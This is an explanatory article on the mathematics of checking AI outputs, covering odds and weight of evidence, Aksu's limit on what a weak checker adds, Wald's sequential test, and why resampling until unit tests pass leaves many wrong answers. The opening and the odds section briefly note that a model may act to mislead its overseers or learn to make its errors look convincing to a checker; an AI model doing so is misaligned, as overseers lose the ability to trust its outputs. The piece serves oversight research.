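# How Much a Weak Checker Can Add: Information Limits on Verification and the Case for Independent Evidence in AI Oversight

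## Checks, odds and evidence

In AI oversight, verification means examining a system's output before anyone relies on it. A person may read an answer, a program may test a piece of code, or one language model may grade another's work. The producer is the system or person that made the output, and the checker is the person, model or program that accepts or rejects it. A checker is weak if it often errs or could not do the task itself.

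Weak checkers matter because AI systems increasingly do work that their supervisors cannot fully judge. Researchers call supervising such systems scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the ability to give models reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after the models reach broadly human-level performance. By then, a model may know important things that its overseers don't, and it may also be acting to mislead them.

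No system in 2022 broadly exceeded human ability, so Bowman and colleagues used a stand-in called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Non-experts work without expert help, using a model that is more capable than they are at some task. Researchers use experts or an answer key only at the end, to measure how well the non-experts did. The participants answered specialised exam questions and questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read, and they could consult an unreliable chat assistant. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. These results are encouraging, but each comes from only four participants and 100 questions.

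The tasks have since grown much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for the evaluation group METR that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task the leading models could manage doubled every four months on METR's original set, and that METR has now added tasks that would take people far longer. The doubling rate is better established than the lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, while a systematic error in the human completion times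 could change the estimated lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Models do less well where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that they fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a kind of checking. A person with an hour to review long and difficult work is likely to be a weak checker, and a model that takes over the review may be one too.

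### What one verdict does to the odds

A researcher who has the right answers for a sample of outputs can measure two rates for a checker. The true-accept rate, β, is the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, and the false-accept rate, α, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The ratio Λ = β/α is the likelihood ratio of an acceptance. Judging a checker takes both rates. A checker that accepts everything has a perfect β of 1, but its α is also 1, so its acceptances give no evidence that an output is correct.

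Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a mathematical study of how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts, works through a case in which the producer is right 55% of the time and the checker has β = 0.8 and α = 0.2. In 1,000 outputs, the expected counts are these:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 440 | 110 | 550 |
| Wrong output | 90 | 360 | 450 |
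| Total | 530 | 470 | 1,000 |

Of the 530 accepted outputs 440 are correct, so an acceptance raises the probability of correctness from 0.55 to 440/530, or 0.83.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so the odds that the producer's output is correct start at 550 to 450, or 1.22. The checker keeps a fraction β of the 550 correct outputs and a fraction α of the 450 wrong ones. The odds among the outputs it keeps are 440 to 90, or 4.89, which is 1.22 multiplied by β/α = 4.

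The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives the two probabilities

P(correct | accept) = P(accept | correct) × P(correct) / P(accept)

P(wrong | accept) = P(accept | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(accept)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(accept) and leaves the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after acceptance = odds before × β/α

A rejection multiplies the odds by (1 − β)/(1 − α). Here that factor is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so the odds fall to 0.31 and the probability to 0.23.

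The probability that an accepted output is correct can differ from β, because it also depends on how often the producer is right. If the producer is right only 10% of the time, acceptance by the same checker raises the odds that an output is correct from 0.11 to 0.44. That is a probability of 0.31, so the accepted output is still more likely to be wrong than right.

The rule also needs values of β and α that hold for the producer being checked. Aksu assumes that the checker's errors are independent of the producer's, once we know whether the output is correct. A producer whose mistakes look convincing, either by chance or because it has learned to make them so, can raise α and lower Λ without any change in the checker.

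### Weight of evidence

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in nats. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each verdict adds or subtracts a fixed amount of log-odds. The producer above starts at ln 1.22 = 0.20 nats. An acceptance adds ln 4 = 1.39, for a total of 1.59. A second acceptance, from an equally good checker whose errors are independent of the first's, adds another 1.39 and raises the probability to 0.95. A rejection from the second checker would instead have subtracted 1.39 and returned the probability to 0.55.

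This regularity doesn't show up in percentage points. One acceptance raises the probability by 28 points and another by only 12, although both are equally strong evidence.

In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime manuscript that stayed secret for decades, Turing (2015) calls the odds form of Bayes' rule the "factor principle" and illustrates it with invented statistics about a dead man. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the starting odds are 1 to 4. Two-thirds of heart-failure victims die in bed, compared with a quarter of other men, so learning that the man died in bed multiplies the odds by 8/3. His father's death from heart failure adds a factor of 12/5, and his ground-floor bedroom a factor of 10. Together the three factors multiply the odds by 64, to 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

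Real codebreaking could involve thousands of such factors. Turing's section at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, was attacking the German naval Enigma cipher. Zabell (2023) explains in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* that logarithms let the staff add scores instead of multiplying. Turing named the unit the ban, after the town of Banbury, where printers made the score sheets. In practice, the codebreakers counted in tenths of a ban, or decibans. An acceptance with Λ = 4 is worth about 6 decibans.

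I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, introduced the idea to the open statistical literature after the war under the name "weight of evidence". Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, traced that name to an 1878 paper by the philosopher Charles Peirce. Good later qualified the credit because he thought Peirce had made a mistake in the definition.

Good also had an argument for why the logarithm is the right measure. In Good, in *Weight of Evidence*|

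A survey from the 1980s assumes that the weight of a piece of evidence depends only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. It also assumes that the final probability of the hypothesis depends only on that weight and the initial probability, and that weights add up. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the only measure that meets these conditions, apart from the choice of unit.

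### Average evidence

Before the checker looks at an output, nobody can tell which verdict will come. The value of a check in advance is therefore an average over its possible verdicts. Let P1 stand for the probabilities of the verdicts on a correct output (β for accept, 1 − β for reject) and P0 for their probabilities on a wrong one (α and 1 − α). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log likelihood ratio over verdicts drawn from P1:

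D(P1||P0) = β ln(β/α) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/(1 − α))

For β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, a correct output gains 1.39 nats four times in five and loses 1.39 nats the rest of the time, so the average gain is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39, or 0.83 nats (the match with the probability 0.83 is a coincidence). Aksu's limit on a single check is a theorem about this average.

A high Λ does not guarantee a high divergence. A stricter checker with β = 0.5 and α = 0.1 has Λ = 5, so an acceptance from it is stronger evidence than an acceptance from a checker with Λ = 4. But it rejects half of all correct outputs, and its divergence is only 0.51 nats. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. For this checker, D(P0||P1), the average evidence against a wrong output, is 0.37 nats.

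According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the measure to tell statistical populations apart. Turing had already calculated the same quantity, as an expected weight of evidence, to judge a codebreaking procedure before anyone ran it. He noted that it is never negative, so on average evidence favours the true hypothesis. A single piece of evidence can still mislead, and the weights can vary widely around their average. In an example from Good, the weights follow a bell curve with an average of 16 decibans (a factor of 40), and about one result in six falls below 4 decibans (a factor of 2.5).

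KL divergence depends only on the checker's two rates, while mutual information also depends on how often the producer is right. Mutual information is the average amount by which a verdict reduces uncertainty about correctness. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, the average of −ln p over the possible answers. If the producer is right 55% of the time, the uncertainty is 0.69 nats, close to the maximum for a yes-or-no question. After a verdict from the checker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, an average of 0.50 nats remains, so the mutual information is 0.19 nats. If the producer were right 99% of the time, the initial uncertainty would be only 0.056 nats, and the same checker would remove 0.008 of them, although its KL divergence would still be 0.83.

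### Shared errors and reprocessed evidence

We can add up weights of evidence only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. Two checks are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the output is correct, learning one verdict doesn't change the probability of the other. In Turing's example, if we already knew that the man died of heart failure, learning that he slept on the ground floor should not make it any more likely that he died in bed. The same must hold if we knew that he died of something else.

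Suppose two checkers each have β = 0.8 and α = 0.2. If they are conditionally independent, both accept a correct output with probability 0.64 and a wrong one with probability 0.04, so their joint acceptance multiplies the odds that the output is correct by 16. If one checker copies the other, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and joint acceptance multiplies the odds by 4, the same as one checker's acceptance alone. In an intermediate case, after one checker has accepted an output, the other accepts it 90% of the time if it is correct and 60% of the time if it is wrong, so the second acceptance multiplies the odds by a further 1.5. Each checker's own β and α are the same in all three cases, so testing the checkers one at a time would not reveal the difference.

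Checkers can agree often without sharing errors. Even under conditional independence, one acceptance raises the chance of another from 53% to 70%, because an accepted output is more likely to be correct. To detect shared errors, a researcher has to compare the verdicts separately on outputs known to be correct and outputs known to be wrong.

The data-processing inequality covers what happens when someone reworks evidence without gathering more. Let C stand for whether the output is correct and Z for everything the checker can observe about it. The checker forms its verdict W from Z, perhaps with some randomness, and has no other access to the truth. Then

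I(C; W) ≤ I(C; Z)

where I denotes mutual information. Suppose a clerk copies out the checker's verdicts and gets one in ten backwards. In the copy β is 0.74 and α is 0.26, and the mutual information has dropped from 0.19 nats to 0.12. A faultless copy would keep all 0.19, and so would a ten-page report that the clerk wrote from the verdict alone, provided a reader could recover the verdict from it. No rewriting could bring the figure above 0.19.

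Similarly, discarding part of the evidence cannot increase the KL divergence. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), a paper on when to pass cases from AI scorers to people, uses this rule in its proofs. Two conditionally independent checks with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2 have a combined divergence of 1.66 nats. A supervisor who records only whether both checks accepted keeps 1.42 nats, because she can no longer tell one rejection from two.

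By contrast, adding new observations to Z never lowers the information it carries and may raise it, a companion result listed in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Both results ignore the effort of extracting the information. A written proof may settle whether a theorem is true, but a reader who cannot follow the proof learns little from it.

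## The limit on a single check: Aksu's 2026 theorem

Theorem 7.1 of *Odds Law*, which Aksu calls an "information ceiling", has two parts. One gives the average evidence that a verdict provides about a correct output, and the other limits what any number of checkers can achieve when they all work from the same evidence.

### Statement and proof

Let C = 1 if the output is correct and C = 0 if it is wrong, and let W be the checker's verdict. P1 and P0 are again the probabilities of the verdicts on correct and on wrong outputs. The first part of the theorem is an equation:

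average of (log-odds after W − log-odds before W), given C = 1, equals D(P1||P0)

The proof starts from Bayes' rule. Whatever verdict w the checker gives,

odds after w = odds before × P1(w)/P0(w)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log-odds after w − log-odds before = ln(P1(w)/P0(w))

The starting odds don't appear on the right, so a verdict adds the same amount of log-odds whether the producer is usually right or usually wrong. A correct output receives the verdict w with probability P1(w). The average change for a correct output is therefore

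Σ P1(w) ln(P1(w)/P0(w))

where the sum runs over all possible verdicts. This is the definition of D(P1||P0), which completes the proof.

For the checker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, this average is the 0.83 nats worked out earlier. The proof works for any number of possible verdicts, so it also covers a checker that gives marks out of ten.

### An average, with no cap on one acceptance

This part of the theorem fixes an average, which a single acceptance can exceed, so "ceiling" is a misleading name for it. Here an acceptance adds 1.39 nats, two-thirds more than the average of 0.83.

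One acceptance adds ln(β/α) nats, which grows without limit as α approaches zero. Suppose a checker accepts half of all correct outputs and one wrong output in a thousand. Its acceptance adds ln 500 = 6.21 nats, and its verdict on a correct output adds 2.76 nats on average, counting rejections. If it never accepted a wrong output, one acceptance would prove the output correct and the divergence would be infinite. Even then, the checker would reject half of the correct outputs, and each of those would lose 0.69 nats.

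For wrong outputs, the average change in log-odds is −D(P0||P1), with the two distributions reversed. The checker that never accepts a wrong output has an infinite D(P1||P0), but its D(P0||P1) is only 0.69, because it rejects every wrong output and a rejection is weak evidence that the output is wrong.

*A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, a declassified paper by Good, gives a rule for comparing the two averages when a check has two outcomes. The average gain for a correct output is smaller than the average loss for a wrong one exactly when β is greater than 1 − α, meaning that the checker accepts correct outputs at a higher rate than it rejects wrong ones. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.5, correct outputs gain 0.37 nats on average and wrong ones lose 0.51. Acceptances from this lenient checker are weak evidence, but it rejects so few correct outputs that a rejection cuts the odds that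 an output is correct to a fifth of their previous value.

Both averages assume that the truth is known, but a supervisor doesn't know it. From her point of view, a check leaves the average probability of correctness unchanged. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 530 move up to a probability of 0.83 and 470 move down to 0.23, so the average is still 0.55. This is true of every checker. A check sorts outputs into better and worse groups, and the work improves only when someone acts on the sorting, for instance by discarding or redoing what the checker rejected.

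Mutual information measures how much the checker's verdict reduces uncertainty about correctness. At even starting odds, that uncertainty is one bit (ln 2, or 0.69 nats). A verdict from the checker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2 leaves 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. No checker can provide more than one bit about a yes-or-no question, even if its KL divergence is infinite.

### What the checker can see

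The other part of Theorem 7.1 concerns checkers whose verdicts all depend on the same evidence Z. No cascade of such checkers can reach a better decision than the best decision possible from Z directly. Aksu derives this from the data-processing inequality.

The rule that discarding evidence cannot increase the KL divergence gives a matching limit. Let Q1 and Q0 be the distributions of Z for correct and for wrong outputs. Then

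D(P1||P0) ≤ D(Q1||Q0)

Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, writes the loss exactly as the divergence that remains in Z once the verdict is known, averaged over the verdicts on correct outputs. This average is never negative, which proves the inequality.

As an invented example, suppose a reviewer can tell only whether an output looks clean, doubtful or flawed, with these frequencies:

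| Appearance | Among correct outputs | Among wrong outputs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Doubtful | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Flawed | 20% | 80% | 1/4 |

The divergence of this evidence is 1.08 nats. A reviewer who accepts everything that looks clean or doubtful has β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, which gives a divergence of 0.83 nats. The other 0.25 nats are lost because the reviewer gives clean and doubtful outputs the same verdict, although the likelihood ratio for a clean appearance is five times that for a doubtful one. Reporting all three grades would preserve the full 1.08 nats. Combining the two grades would lose no information if they had the same likelihood ratio.

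A stricter reviewer who accepts only clean outputs has β = 0.5 and α = 0.05. Her acceptances multiply the odds by 10 instead of 4, yet her divergence is also 0.83 nats. No reviewer with this evidence can raise the odds by more than a factor of 10 with one acceptance, because β/α is a weighted average of the likelihood ratios of the appearances she accepts, and none of those ratios exceeds 10. The largest likelihood ratio in the evidence therefore limits how much a single acceptance can raise the odds, while the average is limited by the divergence of the evidence.

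A second checker that rereads the same signal can still add information, so Aksu's conclusion that such checkers are redundant is slightly too strong. If the lenient reviewer has accepted an output, the strict reviewer's acceptance multiplies the odds by a further 2.5, because it shows that the output looked clean and not doubtful. Together, the two acceptances multiply the odds by 10. Wrongly treating them as independent would give 4 × 10 = 40. A third reviewer with the same evidence would then add nothing.

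Aksu also states, using Fano's inequality, that mutual information limits the reliability a system can achieve. This holds when someone must judge every output. With 0.28 bits of information at even starting odds, that person will be wrong at least 20% of the time, and following the checker's verdicts achieves that rate. But *Odds Law* defines reliability as the share of correct answers among those the system returns, and allows the system to return nothing. Mutual information doesn't cap reliability in that sense, because a system that may abstain can gain reliability by returning fewer answers. For example, a checker with β = 0.5 and α = 0 provides only 0.31 bits at even odds, yet everything it accepts is correct.

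### Five acceptances in a row

The amplification theorem, Theorem 5.1 of *Odds Law*, applies to a system that returns an output only if k conditionally independent checkers all accept it. The odds are then multiplied by the product of the likelihood ratios. If every checker has the same Λ > 1 and the producer is right with probability p, the system reaches a reliability of 1 − δ once

k ≥ [ln((1 − δ)/δ) − ln(p/(1 − p))] / ln Λ

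Raising the probability from 55% to 99.9% means raising the log-odds from 0.20 to 6.91, a difference of 6.71 nats. With Λ = 4, each acceptance adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, so five acceptances are enough (6.71 / 1.39 ≈ 4.8). They raise the probability from 55% to 83%, 95.1%, 98.7%, 99.7% and finally 99.92%. Cutting the error rate by another factor of ten would take between one and two more acceptances.

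However, a correct output passes all five checks only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. Out of 1,000 outputs, the system returns about 180, nearly all of them correct, and rejects 370 other correct ones. Aksu has the system generate a new output after each failure, and it needs 5.5 outputs on average to get one that passes. Each output takes one call to produce and five to check, so the total is about 33 calls, or 19 if the system stops checking an output after its first rejection.

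Aksu estimates that majority voting among independent attempts would take about 1,400 calls to reach the same target, and describes checking as "roughly two orders of magnitude cheaper". But the 1,400 figure comes from a conservative inequality. About 950 votes would be enough, which reduces checking's advantage to a factor of 30 to 50.

Aksu proves that stacking fails only when Λ = 1. A checker with Λ = 1 accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information, no matter how many are combined. A checker with Λ below 1 is useful once its verdicts are reversed. For example, if it accepts 30% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones, a rejection multiplies the odds that the output is correct by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75.

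Just above the threshold, stacking checks works in theory but not in practice. With β = 0.52 and α = 0.48, it takes 84 acceptances in a row to get from 55% to 99.9%, and a correct output has less than one chance in 10²³ of receiving them. Aksu notes that regenerating outputs can multiply the work required by as much as 1/βᵏ and treats this factor as small when β is near 1, but it is prohibitively large for a checker that rejects almost half of all correct outputs.

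### Wald's test: counting rejections too

Discarding an output at the first rejection wastes evidence. For a checker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, one acceptance cancels one rejection, so a supervisor could keep a running score, adding one point for each acceptance and subtracting one for each rejection. She accepts the output if the score reaches +5 and rejects it if the score reaches −5. At +5 the odds have risen by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024, the same as after five acceptances in a row.

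On a correct output, the score rises by an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points per check, so reaching +5 takes about 5/0.6 = 8.3 checks. The divergence gives the same answer, since five points equal 6.93 nats and each check adds 0.83 on average. The number of checks varies between outputs. About a third of correct outputs need only five, three-quarters need at most nine, and 8% need more than thirteen.

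The results for 1,000 outputs, with rounded expected counts, are:

| Rule | Checks per output | Correct outputs accepted (of 550) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 450) | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 | 440 | 90 | 83% |
| Five acceptances in a row, stopping at the first rejection | 2.4 | 180 | 0.14 | 99.92% |
| Running score, stopping at +5 or −5 | 8.3 | 549.5 | 0.44 | 99.92% |

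The running score keeps three times as many correct outputs at the same reliability. Which rule takes less work depends on how hard outputs are to produce. To obtain one accepted output, the five-in-a-row rule uses about 13 checks and 5.5 outputs, and the running score uses 15 checks and 1.8 outputs. If producing an output takes as much work as a check, the totals are close, at 19 and 17. If each output takes a week's work, the running score is far better. The running score also makes the very weak checker with β = 0.52 and α = 0.48 usable. For a correct output, the score rises by 0.04 per check on average and needs to reach +84, so acceptance takes about 2,100 checks, which is a lot but possible.

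A supervisor who keeps checking will not eventually accept every output, however long she continues. Turing noticed, and Good recorded, that the average factor against a true hypothesis is exactly 1. On a wrong output, the checker multiplies the odds of correctness by 4 one time in five and by 1/4 the rest of the time, so the average factor is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1. The average of the combined factor stays at 1 however many checks follow. The probability that the combined factor reaches 1,024 is therefore at most 1/1,024, because if it were higher, those cases alone would push the average above 1. Balsubramani proves a general version that holds at every moment, so the supervisor can stop whenever she likes without raising the risk of accepting a wrong output above this limit.

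The running score is a case of the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald introduced to statistics in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The tester adds up log likelihood ratios as observations arrive and stops when the total crosses an upper or a lower threshold. Turing had already suggested using such thresholds and estimating the number of trials in advance. According to Good, Turing didn't work out the theory of the random walk that the total follows, and Wald, who discovered the method independently, took that theory much further.

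For two fully specified hypotheses, Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average of any test that meets the same limits on its error rates, as *Beyond First-order Asymptotics in Sequential Mean Testing* (2026) notes. KL divergence shows how few that is. Let B be the probability that a whole checking procedure ends by accepting a correct output, and A the probability that it ends by accepting a wrong one. Two of Balsubramani's results combine into a lower limit. First, the divergence of the full record of verdicts equals the average number of checks on a correct output times the divergence of one check. Second, the final decision depends only on that record, so its divergence cannot be larger. Hence

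average number of checks × D(P1||P0) ≥ B ln(B/A) + (1 − B) ln((1 − B)/(1 − A))

For the running score, B is 0.999 and A is 0.00098, so the right-hand side is 6.92 nats. Dividing by 0.83 gives a minimum of 8.3 checks, which the running score attains. The average in Aksu's theorem therefore limits what a long run of checks can do. One lucky acceptance can provide far more evidence than the average, but a procedure that must decide correctly on nearly all outputs can gather evidence only at the average rate.

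All these figures depend on knowing β and α. If the supervisor believes α is 0.2 but it is really 0.4, five straight acceptances multiply the odds by 32 instead of 1,024. The reliability is then 97.5% instead of 99.92%, so the error rate is 31 times what the supervisor believes.

Assuming the wrong rates can also make sequential testing slow. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) explains that when the assumed model is far enough from the truth, a sequential test can need more observations on average than a test of fixed size. If the checker accepts each output in a confusing group half the time, whether the output is correct or wrong, the running score drifts in neither direction and takes 25 checks on average to reach +5 or −5. It ends at +5 half the time, and the supervisor then raises the odds that the output is correct by a factor of 1,024, even though the checks gave no evidence about whether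 it is.

### The evidence for the theorem

The mathematics is sound and uses older results. The first part of the theorem rests on Turing's wartime work on weights of evidence, and Aksu's proof of the second part cites the data-processing inequality from a standard textbook. The contribution of *Odds Law* is to apply these results to systems built from unreliable AI components, alongside rules for voting and dividing up tasks.

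A companion paper, *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026), describes software that directs a model's attempts and the checks on them, and tests the software's logic in a simulation. Each trial generates a correct answer with a fixed probability and then draws verdicts at random using fixed values of β and α. Each result averages 20,000 to 40,000 trials. Starting from 55%, three acceptances from checks with Λ = 8 raised reliability to 99.8%, and checks with Λ = 2 needed nine acceptances to do the same, as the formula predicts (8³ = 2⁹). The simulated reliabilities differed from the formula by at most 0.0019.

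This agreement is evidence that the code is right, but not that real checkers behave this way, because the program draws each verdict independently once it has fixed whether the answer is correct. Under that assumption the formula is a theorem, so only a programming mistake could have caused a large disagreement. Aksu acknowledges that the figures are "simulation outputs, not measurements of a deployed model" and that the errors of real verifiers are not perfectly independent.

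*Odds Law* does not settle what happens when checks share some of their errors. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this case by making some wrong outputs more likely than others to fool every checker. The odds rule then holds exactly for the first check but overstates the evidence from each later one. In one calculated example, a formula that assumes independence predicts that 0.24% of outputs accepted by five checks are wrong, while the true figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. The threshold also changes if the checkers repeatedly reject some correct outputs. An average Λ above 1 then guarantees only that the first check helps, and later checks can make the accepted outputs less reliable. Han tested the model only on synthetic data.

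## Trying again until a fixed test passes

Resampling is a common method in which the producer generates new answers until one passes a fixed check. For example, a programmer might have a model rewrite a function until it passes a set of unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Each independent check that accepts an answer adds evidence about it, but extra attempts only make it more likely that some answer will pass. They don't make a passing answer more likely to be correct.

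### The ceiling

Suppose each new answer is correct with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. A single attempt yields a correct answer that passes with probability pβ, and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p)α. The producer throws away everything else. Whichever attempt ends the search, the accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

P(correct | accept) = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

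The odds that an accepted answer is correct are pβ to (1 − p)α, or p/(1 − p) × β/α. This is the odds rule for one check, and it doesn't depend on the number of attempts. When p = 0.27 and the familiar checker has β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, the odds rise from 0.37 to 1.48, so an accepted answer is correct with probability 0.60.

More attempts do help the system to return something. Write a = pβ for the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and s = pβ + (1 − p)α for the chance that it is accepted at all. The search ends with a correct answer on attempt k if the test rejects the first k − 1 answers and the next is correct and accepted, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹a. Adding these up over N attempts gives

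S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that this formula also holds when a system draws all N answers at once and picks one at random from those that pass. Picking at random is the same as shuffling the answers and taking the first that passes. For the example, the formula gives:

| Attempts allowed | At least one answer is correct | System returns a correct answer | System returns a wrong answer |
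|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 22% | 15% |
| 5 | 79% | 53% | 36% |
| 10 | 96% | 59% | 40% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 60% | 40% |

After ten attempts, the producer has almost certainly found a correct answer, but the test often accepts a wrong one first. In every row, two-fifths of the returned answers are wrong.

The ceiling matters less when α is tiny. Iyengar shows that an imperfect test lowers the success rate by at most Nα(1 − p) compared with a test that never accepts a wrong answer. If α is one in ten thousand, the reduction over a hundred attempts is less than one percentage point.

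### A stricter test

Raising the ceiling requires a higher likelihood ratio. With p = 0.27, reaching 95% would require Λ = 51. If a checker gives scores, a supervisor may be able to increase Λ by demanding a higher score. The reviewer who accepted only clean-looking outputs had β = 0.5 and α = 0.05, which would raise the ceiling here from 0.60 to 0.79. The producer would then need an average of 5.8 attempts per acceptance, up from 2.8. That reviewer has no stricter standard to apply, so 0.79 is the highest ceiling this evidence allows.

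Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the accuracy of such methods depends on the checker's ROC curve, which plots β against α as the threshold moves. Resampling and picking the highest-scoring of many answers both approach the same accuracy as computation grows without limit. In general, nobody can predict that accuracy from results with a few samples, because it depends on how well the checker separates right from wrong answers at the very top of its score range, and a small trial contains few answers from there.

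A strict threshold can also do harm when there are few attempts. Iyengar examined a coding agent's attempts to fix real software bugs, with a language model estimating whether each fix was right. With one attempt per bug, rejecting every fix that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected good fixes and the agent had no second try. Iyengar's planning method uses a small sample of graded attempts to set the threshold. It set no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. With two or more attempts, however, submitting the highest-scoring fix did better than any threshold tested.

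### Programs that pass and are still wrong

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to the ceiling when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying more often. They tested models on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks with unit tests written by people. They used the original tests as the checker and counted a solution as correct only if it also passed the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

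One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A small model called CodeGen-6B wrote one that also converted those numbers to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the function passed.

Such errors were common enough to stop several weaker models from ever matching GPT-4o. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing solutions are, the weak model can't catch up by trying again, because retries produce more passing solutions but don't make them more likely to be correct. Much of the problem came from a subset of poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of passing solutions were correct.

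The experiment is a fairly favourable case for resampling, since people wrote the tests and the researchers assumed that the tests never rejected a correct solution. Tests written by a model might be worse. But the tasks were short, and the results show little about how large the gap would be for other kinds of work.

### Later passes come from harder problems

So far p has been the same on every attempt, but it varies a great deal between problems, so an average can mislead. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce a correct answer to 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. After thousands of attempts, the model has solved 98% of the problems at least once, but the accuracy of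 majority voting, which returns the model's most common answer, stays near 43%.

Unequal difficulty also lowers accuracy below the ceiling for the average problem. Suppose a producer has a 54% chance of solving half of the problems on each attempt and never solves the rest, so its average is still 27%. The test has β = 0.8 and α = 0.2 on every problem. With one attempt per problem, 60% of accepted answers are correct. This share falls to 49% with up to five attempts and 41% with unlimited attempts, because the solvable problems tend to have an answer accepted early, while on the others the producer keeps trying until the test accepts a wrong answer.

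Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in their data and asked what it means for someone harmed by bad code. They gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each wrong solution that passed a penalty of 0 to 8, then averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the samples. They treated computation as free. Even so, when the penalty for a false pass was four times the value of a correct solution, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

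A simplified model in the same paper shows why the limit is so low. Using rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, it treats 58% of tasks as easy (the model solves them 87% of the time) and the rest as hard (13%). The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of wrong ones. These values give the following probabilities for each attempt that takes place:

| Attempt | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted |
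|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2, after one rejection | 26% | 19% |
| 3, after two rejections | 15% | 21% |

A rejection is evidence that the task is hard. By the third attempt, a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If accepting a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the programmer should stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, she shouldn't try at all.

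The low limits don't hold for every model. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, false passes increased more slowly with the number of attempts, so more attempts were worthwhile when a false pass did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Stronger models' mistakes are more likely to pass a test, but their passing answers are still more likely to be correct because they make fewer mistakes overall. The false-accept rate α is the share of wrong answers that pass. A user who sees only passing answers cares about the share of those that are wrong, which is (1 − p)α / (pβ + (1 − p)α), where p is the share of the producer's answers that are right and β is the share of right answers that pass.

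Using the HumanEval+ data, Iyengar found that α rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between ability and α was 0.97. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with α = 1.5%, a strong one is right 90% of the time with α = 31%, and the tests accept every correct answer. In 1,000 attempts, the weak model produces 100 correct answers and about 14 wrong ones that pass, so 12% of its passing answers are wrong. The strong model produces 900 correct answers and 31 wrong ones that pass, so 3% of its passing answers are wrong.

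Researchers make the confusion worse by using "false positive rate" for two different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of passing solutions that are wrong, and found that this share falls as models improve. Iyengar uses it for α, and presents the rise in α as a replication of their finding.

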